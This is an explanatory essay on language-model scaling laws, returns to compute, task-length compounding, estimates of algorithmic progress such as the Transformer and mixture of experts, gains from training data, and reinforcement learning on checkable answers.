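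Extrapolating to the largest budgets is riskier. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors when model size and data are far out of balance, because it treats their effects as independent. They added one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. The new form cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on the largest runs in the researchers' own experiments, which they had kept out of the fit. On another group's data, it cut the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. At frontier scale, the token ratios the two formulas recommend can differ a hundredfold, and a mistake that large would be expensive. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also reports that the choice of formula changes the recommended model size.

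Many developers ignore the rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. For example, Tian and colleagues trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 14 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about a third less training compute. But it would cost more than twice as much to run, so the smaller model can easily be the better choice for a product with many users.

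### A worked example of returns to compute

When developers split the budget well, the size and data terms shrink together, and the reducible loss follows a power law:

L − E = K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Here K is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19 percent, because 10^(−0.093) is about 0.807. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.093), or roughly 1,700, times the compute.

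For a model that starts with a loss of 2.5, further compute has these effects:

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 0.484 | 2.384 | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.391 | 2.291 | 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 2.216 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.255 | 2.155 | 0.061 |

Returns diminish in absolute terms. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, and a unit of compute added during the second increase lowers it only about a twelfth as much as a unit added during the first. In proportional terms, returns are constant, because each tenfold increase removes 19 percent of the remaining reducible loss.

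Cutting the reducible loss by the same percentage each year therefore requires compute to grow exponentially. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and methods stay the same, halving that loss takes about five years. Developers do change their methods, so nobody can read the exponent directly from the loss records that OpenAI published in 2026.

The exponent is uncertain. Porian and colleagues found a value of about 0.1, close to the 0.093 in the example. But Pearce and Song calculate 0.155 from the Chinchilla data with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. Halving the reducible loss would then take only about 90 or 50 times the compute, instead of 1,700. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's team used different text and split it into tokens differently. Gundlach's own Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, small enough that the kinds of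 faults that misled Kaplan and colleagues could affect the results. The figure of 1,700 is best treated as an illustration, since the true number for a frontier model could be far lower.

### Why a curve near its floor looks flat

Over the 10,000-fold increase in the table, the reducible loss falls by 58 percent but the total loss by only 14 percent, because the floor of 1.9 stays fixed. Researchers usually plot loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law without a floor is a straight line. On such a chart, the total loss would flatten from a slope of about −0.021 to one of −0.012. A reader could easily conclude that scaling was failing, although the numbers follow the law exactly. Subtracting the floor before plotting makes the line straight again.

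Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, although they noted that it had to flatten eventually. Leaving out the floor is part of the reason their exponent was so low. When Pearce and Song fitted a formula without a floor to simulated Chinchilla results, again with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they estimate it together with the exponent, and an error in one distorts the other. For the losses in the table, assuming a floor of 1.7 would change the exponent estimated from the first tenfold step from 0.093 to 0.068. The original Chinchilla fit put the floor at 1.69, and the corrected one puts it at 1.82. Chinchilla's own loss should be about 1.97, so its reducible loss, the room left for improvement, was 0.28 under the original fit and 0.16 under the corrected one. The fitted floor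 may not be the true entropy of the text. Pearce and Song allow that it could also reflect limits of the learning method, in which case a better method might get below it.

The best check on a scaling law is to predict a larger run before training it. Porian and colleagues did this with a 901-million-parameter model, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted curve. But that run used only 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training the largest Llama 3 model took several hundred thousand times as many.

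### From loss to completed tasks

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss should be only 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 32 percent of the questions wrong and Gopher 40 percent, so Chinchilla's error rate was about a fifth lower. The models also differed slightly in their training algorithm, but the main difference was how they split computing power between model size and training data.

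The effect can be much larger when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which an AI completes each step correctly with probability p and any mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest task it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Suppose an AI copies 100 invoices into a ledger, and any wrong entry makes the ledger useless. With 98 percent accuracy per invoice, it completes the job 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 99 percent accuracy, it completes the job 37 percent of the time.

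| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

When errors are rare, the achievable task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. Raising accuracy per step from 99.5 to 99.9 percent would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task five times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests made of short tasks can give an illusion of slowing progress.

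Even with compounding, longer tasks require much more compute. Suppose the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, which is only a guess. With an exponent of 0.093, ten times the compute would then make the achievable task 24 percent longer. Each further tenfold increase would lengthen it by another 24 percent, which adds more steps each time.

### Errors are not independent

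The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent, and that the AI never repairs one. None of these assumptions is quite true of real work. Suppose again that an AI gets 99 percent of steps right over many 100-step jobs. It completes no jobs if it makes exactly one mistake in each, but 99 percent of them if all its mistakes fall in one job out of every hundred. The formula's 37 percent lies between these extremes. When a single difficult step causes most failures, making the AI more reliable at the easy steps barely increases the number of jobs it completes.

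Sinha and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions, and their experiments show that accuracy per step isn't constant. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet within 15 turns even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

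One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was. This was true of larger models too. It was not true of Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-correction has the opposite effect, because an AI that notices and fixes a wrong entry can complete jobs far longer than the formula predicts. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, and it is more useful for explaining why task length can grow quickly than for predicting how quickly it will.

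Larger models in the experiment completed many more turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from size were shrinking. They did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family. This is encouraging evidence that increasing model size still brings gains, but the task was artificial, and they caution that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

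Task length has grown much faster than the simple calculation from loss suggests. Sinha and colleagues cite an early-2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, compute growing 4.5-fold a year would lengthen tasks by about 15 percent a year, or 31 percent with the more favourable exponent of 0.178. Either errors on tasks fall much faster than the loss, or most of the growth came from something other than pretraining the same design with more compute. The running-total experiment somewhat supports the second explanation. When models had to add up many numbers in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1,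 the version trained to reason first, completed more than 100.

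## Did efficiency improve through one large step or many small ones?

Developers usually change their methods as they add compute, and since 2012 they have found ways to reach the same loss with far less compute. Researchers broadly agree that the saving is large, but they disagree about whether it came from many inventions or mainly from the Transformer, whose advantage may have kept growing as training runs got bigger.

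### An estimate from published models

The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. For about 230 of these models, they also had the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

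They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

L = E + A/(N·e^(pt))^α + B/(D·e^(qt))^β

Here t is time in years, and p and q are the yearly rates at which methods improve. If p is 0.3, a model performs as well as one with 35 percent more parameters did a year earlier. The researchers compared about 90 variants of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. Their preferred variant omits the floor E because the data were too noisy to determine it.

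According to this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency would have improved 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so even on this estimate, larger training runs contributed more than better methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the Transformer accounts for only about a fifth of the total efficiency gain. Other improvements would have to supply the remaining factor of 3,000. The best evidence for many small steps is that progress didn't clearly slow after 2018. It should have slowed if the Transformer had been the one decisive step.

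However, the fit assumed that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale. If its real advantage grows with compute, the extra gain has to appear elsewhere in the formula, such as in the yearly trend. Ho and colleagues warned about this, and they never saw even a 10,000-fold gain between two actual models in their data. Three variants with more flexible scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, predicted the left-out models almost as well.

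### Why the yearly rate is so uncertain

The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If a laboratory with excellent methods needs only a modest amount of text to beat its rivals, the records will contain strong models trained on little data. Data then appears to matter less than it does, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. The bias can also run the other way, if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data.

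Whitfill suspects the estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives 0.04. The yearly rate of progress equals the time coefficient divided by this exponent, so the higher value would make progress about nine times slower. With the published coefficients, the effectiveness of training data would double every seven years instead of every nine months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had instead attributed their low exponent to the fact that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the competing scaling laws look much alike.

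Other estimates vary widely. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, collected them for an Epoch AI newsletter in 2026. The central estimates for pretraining range from 3× to 20× a year, with error bars from 1.1× to 300×. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, though he says it could easily change. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a lower guess of about 4× a year, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025.

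Some of these estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a chosen level of performance falls. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and 0.7 months at 88 percent. This method is also poorly suited to testing whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lacked enough suitable models at different levels of compute to check this.

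### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the method while holding everything else fixed. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
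| Normalising before each sublayer instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, an older training algorithm | 1.67 |
| Rotary position code instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, a relative of ReLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Together, the improvements raise efficiency by less than these figures suggest. The researchers built an early-style Transformer by reverting four components of a modern one: the activation, the normalisation, the position code and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the same method predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted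 curves, the two measured gains were 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, still below the predictions.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by comparing networks to cars. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Putting one old component into a modern network may likewise hurt performance more than that component did in the networks of its time, so experiments that make such swaps exaggerate the value of each improvement.

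Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran a similar experiment on somewhat larger models. They combined layer normalisation, rotary positions and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on a graphics processor. The combined gain was 3.5 times in a model with about 50 million parameters and 1.8 times in one with about 110 million. Both were only slightly below the product of the separate gains, so the large losses from combining improvements may be specific to Gundlach's setup.

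The fall from 3.5 to 1.8 counts against Sanderson and colleagues' classification of these three improvements as independent of compute. Multi-query attention and sparse attention showed the opposite pattern. They made the smaller model much less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, but the larger one only slightly less so. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would have taken. Still, there is no good reason to assume that a refinement's value stays constant as models grow.

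At small scale, the known improvements combine to far less than a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their measured 7.9 by rough values from the literature: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### The Transformer's lead widens with compute

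Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they fitted a power law, a/C^α, to the best results of each design:

| Design | a | Scaling exponent α |
|---|---|---|
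| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers scale almost alike, while the LSTM improves much more slowly. The formula for the compute-equivalent gain follows directly from the two curves. Let the old method have the constants a₁ and α₁ and the new method a₂ and α₂. By definition, the new method with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old method with compute C:

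a₁/C^α₁ = a₂/(C/f)^α₂

Multiplying out gives

(C/f)^α₂ = (a₂/a₁) · C^α₁

Taking the root of order α₂ and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1−α₁/α₂)

When the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of compute. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, that power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's gain. The formula gives a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations and 26 at 10¹⁸. It also implies that the LSTM would be the better choice below about 10¹³ operations, which fits other researchers' finding that LSTMs are more efficient at very small scale.

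### How one invention can look like steady yearly progress

Suppose a company adopts the early-style Transformer in 2017 and never changes it, but increases its training compute 4.1-fold every year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The Transformer's gain over an LSTM is proportional to the Transformer's training compute raised to the power α₂/α₁ − 1. With the exponents above, this power is 0.33, so the gain rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

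| Year | Compute, relative to 2017 | Gain over an LSTM, relative to 2017 | Gain over the 2017 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2021 | 283 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,750 | 16 | 1 |

Compute grows exponentially over time, and the efficiency gain in this example is a power of compute, so the gain grows exponentially too. On a logarithmic chart it would be a straight line, the same shape that a steady stream of inventions would produce, even though the example includes no inventions after 2017.

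Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for modern Transformers with mixture of experts. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year. Measured against dense Transformers, its growth rate is zero, because the researchers assume that mixture of experts gives a fixed twofold gain. Both figures are correct, but the 63 percent reflects the growing benefit of an old invention, while the zero reflects what new methods have added.

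It is less clear that this effect produced the trend Ho and colleagues found. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the 2024 dataset contains many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. If later Transformers had been no better than earlier ones at equal compute, the fit could in principle have shown it, but dates and compute rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

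Ho and colleagues also repeated their estimate without the Transformers. If the Transformers' widening lead caused most of the measured progress, the remaining designs should have improved more slowly. Their estimated halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset. That would count against the one-invention explanation, but the 95 percent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data are compatible with fast progress, slow progress or decline.

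### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer trained with Kaplan's split between parameters and text | 352 | 72% |
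| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

Most of the last row comes from the assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from the modern components in the experiments.

The factor of 3.7 uses the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones give about 2.4. The product of the two factors stays at about 1,300, because the researchers measured a Transformer with a good split and then calculated how much worse it would have been with Kaplan's. A smaller second factor therefore makes the first one larger. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022.

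Nearly all of this gain depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected over ten years under Moore's law. A university group with a small budget has therefore gained far less from better algorithms than a company at the frontier.

The estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could account for the gap. The gap may be wider, because Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but the original extrapolation starts in 2014. An eight-month halving time over eleven years would give a gain of more than 90,000. The first version of Gundlach's paper, which Epoch AI discusses, gives a figure of over 20,000, but for a larger amount of compute, about 10²³ operations.

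### Weak points in the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the curves must be extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude to reach 2023. Writing about the first version for Epoch AI, Ho called this "heroically extrapolating". Over that distance, small changes in slope greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25 percent in each direction. With the curves fixed to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In every case, though, the Transformer and the Chinchilla split together accounted for most of the gain.

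The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. But the field spent years learning to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same work for LSTMs. In these experiments, the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, while a Transformer could attend across 128. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. But 128 tokens is very short for a Transformer, which probably gains more from long texts than an LSTM does.

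Results from 2017 offer a partial check. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's efficiency gain was about 77-fold at that year's compute levels. Using the translation results in "Attention Is All You Need", Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. For example, the best earlier English-to-German system, which combined several networks, took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, while the base Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and did slightly better. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison on English-to-French translation that found a 61-fold gain over a recurrent design from 2014.

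These gains are smaller than 77 but much larger than 7.9, and they come from training runs hundreds of times bigger than Gundlach's smallest ones. The task was different, and the strongest rivals in 2017 already used attention, so the Transformer's lead over them would be smaller than its lead over a plain LSTM. The results agree closely enough to suggest that the lead widened up to about 10¹⁹ operations. Beyond that, the only evidence is the extrapolated curve, because nobody has trained a plain LSTM at the scale of a modern frontier model.

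The claim that later refinements don't depend on scale is also a little too strong. The exponents of the early-style and the modern Transformer differ slightly, at 0.089 and 0.093. By the formula above, that difference would nearly double the refinements' combined gain between 10¹⁶ operations and the compute of 2023. This increase is still tiny compared with the growth in the Transformer's own gain.

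Some economists accept the result with fewer reservations. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that Gundlach's experiments "show conclusively" that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong model. It offers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. The experiments make a constant multiplier hard to defend for the step from LSTMs to Transformers. But they don't establish the size of that step at frontier scale to within a factor of ten, and they leave out post-training and nearly all changes in data.

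### Mixture of experts may be a second scale-dependent step

Gundlach and colleagues took their factor of 2 for mixture of experts from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that this understates the case for scale dependence, because newer experiments show a larger gain that grows with compute. In one of these studies, Tian and colleagues predict a gain of more than a factor of 7 at 10²² operations.

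Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) report an even larger gain in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Their fitted law predicts that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations matches a dense Transformer trained with 20 times as many. Above 10²⁵ operations, the dense Transformer would need more than 40 times as many.

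Krajewski and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for why Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the lead of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones shrank as models grew. Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger ones, and made each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward network. Krajewski's team increased the training text along with the model size and used smaller, more numerous experts. With both changes, the lead widened as models grew.

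The newer studies agree that the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, but they disagree on its size. At 10²⁰ operations, the formula fitted by Tian and colleagues gives a gain of between 4 and 5 for their recommended design, compared with 20 in the other study. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter according to Tian and colleagues and by about 15 percent according to the other study. Mixture of experts therefore seems to depend on scale much more weakly than the Transformer, whose lead over the LSTM roughly doubles with each such increase.

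Even so, a higher estimate for mixture of experts could noticeably change the breakdown. Replacing the factor of 2 in Gundlach's calculation with 7 raises the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, lowers the Transformer's share from 72 to 63 percent, and gives mixture of experts about 21 percent. With a factor of 20, the total would be 33,600, more than the 22,000 that needed explaining.

These larger figures don't apply to the years up to 2023, because the recipes behind them date from 2024 and 2025. They are more relevant to the models of 2026, nearly all of which use many small experts. For these models, a change that keeps attention intact may give the same benefit as 7 to 20 times the compute or more, which is close to the Transformer's advantage in 2017. The claim that everything since the Transformer has been minor refinement was roughly right for 2023 but is probably wrong now.

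The pattern is still very uneven. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a member of Sanderson's team, attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to changes that need large amounts of compute, nearly all of them the Transformer and its derivatives. That figure is a rough judgement, and the team's estimate that mixture of experts improved efficiency by a factor of 7 to 11 shows why. The upper end comes from comparing the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which ran on different chips and differed in many other ways. But the ranking matches Gundlach's, with one very large step, a smaller one later, and many changes worth less than a factor of 2 each.

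### How much have other improvements added since 2018?

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the small components Gundlach's team examined, and perhaps 2 for tricks they didn't test. He wrote the post quickly and says he has no experience training language models, so the last factor in particular is a guess. If mixture of experts contributed a factor of 7, the total would be about 20 instead of 10.

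One reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. Muon, a newer training algorithm, might alone double efficiency. A member of the team replied that their paper covers only the period up to mid-2023, before most of the changes on the reader's list. The reply is fair, but it means the paper is weak evidence about progress since then.

Amodei's guess is much harder to reconcile with tenfold progress, because efficiency that grew fourfold a year would grow more than 16,000-fold in seven years. Several readers pointed out that he was describing the rate in 2025, and that the rate may have been lower in earlier years. Byrnes thinks this explains only a small part of the difference, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 percent of the time, and this drops to 40 percent when the company builds a larger cluster. If its engineers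 then bring the figure back to 60 percent, they might reasonably record a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency. But an outsider would already have counted the full benefit of the larger cluster as growth in compute.

Amodei may also have meant something broader than the core learning method. He described gains of about 1.2-fold as frequent, twofold gains as occasional and tenfold gains as rare, and he included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes counts these optimisations separately because no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time, which limits how much they can add. He also leaves out methods for handling long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify, as well as better data and reinforcement learning.

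As a check, Byrnes applied his categories to nanochat, a small open-source language model. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these numbers so that they would multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is consistent with the fall in cost. The largest factor is for training data, which Gundlach's experiments held fixed.

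## How much progress came from data and reinforcement learning instead of the architecture?

Better training data and reinforcement learning could each have brought large gains without any change to the network, and Gundlach's experiments tested neither.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, from the research institute Ai2. They include the period's changes to position codes, normalisation, activation functions and training algorithms.

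The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger scrape of the web and uses much more sophisticated filtering. A typical modern filter is a small model that predicts which pages will improve a language model.

The researchers compared models using ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the newest recipe had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

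The researchers also tested every pairing of seven recipes and seven data collections at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, so better data raised the scores of old and new recipes by roughly the same number of points. The other 12 percent includes random noise, since the researchers trained each pairing only once.

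The gains from data and from the recipe still overlap more than this result suggests. If they were independent, a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from the recipe would combine to 44-fold. But moving from the oldest data and recipe to the newest improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Taken at face value, this means the newest recipe improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.25 once a developer has the newest data. Gundlach's team saw a similar shortfall when they combined improvements to the network.

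The experiment supports only the claim that better text did more for small models than the refinements of the same years. It doesn't compare data with the Transformer itself. GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both dense Transformers, so the factor of 3.7 leaves out the effects of mixture of experts and of the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

The choice of tests also affects how datasets rank. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English prose. The ranking could well be different on programming tests.

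### Would better data help large models as much?

The researchers doubt that their result applies to the largest models. A small model has so little capacity that useless pages take up room good ones could have used, whereas a large model has capacity to spare. The experiment also doesn't measure what they consider the main benefit of architecture work, which is that it made much larger training runs possible.

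Filtering also shrinks the supply of text, which becomes a problem at scale. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, and one of 10²⁵ needs about 6 trillion. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and keeps only the best 2 percent, or 200 billion. The small run doesn't use them all, but the large run has to go through them nearly 30 times. With that much repetition, a larger collection of lower average quality tends to produce a better model, so a strict filter that saves compute in a small experiment can do harm in a large run.

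The size of the newer collections has the opposite effect. OpenWebText was big enough for the runs in this experiment, but a run of 10²⁵ operations would have to repeat it more than 600 times. At that scale, a modern collection would be worth far more than 12 times the compute compared with OpenWebText, because it contains enough text. The figure of 12 could therefore be too high or too low for a frontier model, depending on the older data used for comparison.

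### How much text is left?

Most of these collections are selected from the same web scrapes, and better selection cannot add new pages to them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) states that limits on data quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs.

The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that such a limit on text would make returns to compute diminish even in proportional terms. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, uses each once, and can only make the model larger. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters takes ten times the compute and cuts the reducible loss by 37 percent. The next two tenfold increases cut it by 26 percent and 16 percent. If the text could grow along with the model, each tenfold increase in compute would cut it by about 34 percent.

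People disagree about how close the industry is to this situation. Developers can repeat good text a few times, and they have had years to prepare for a shortage. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google still gained significantly from larger pretraining runs. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Whatever the cause, a shortage of text evidently hadn't stopped progress in pretraining.

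Developers can also have AI write training text. Forethought notes that this synthetic data is often less effective than human writing, and that training on it alone often works less well than mixing in some human text. Forethought also describes a "human-quality ceiling". Filters remove text far below the level of the best human experts, and other methods produce more text close to that level. To exceed it, an AI would have to construct better examples than any it has seen, which is harder and uses more compute.

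We have little evidence so far of how strong this effect will be. Training data has been approaching expert level in many areas, and Forethought acknowledges that if progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the ceiling may not matter much. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding one, so developers with a reliable check can get training data above the human level.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

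Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. Leaving out some technical safeguards, their method works like this:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem. In each one it first writes out its reasoning, up to about 12,000 tokens, and then a solution.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
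3. The program computes an advantage for each attempt, (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The adjusted model moves on to further problems.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, and a better base model can learn from harder ones.

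Reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters but not its layers or attention mechanism. Unlike in pretraining, the model learns from its own attempts, which no human had to write.

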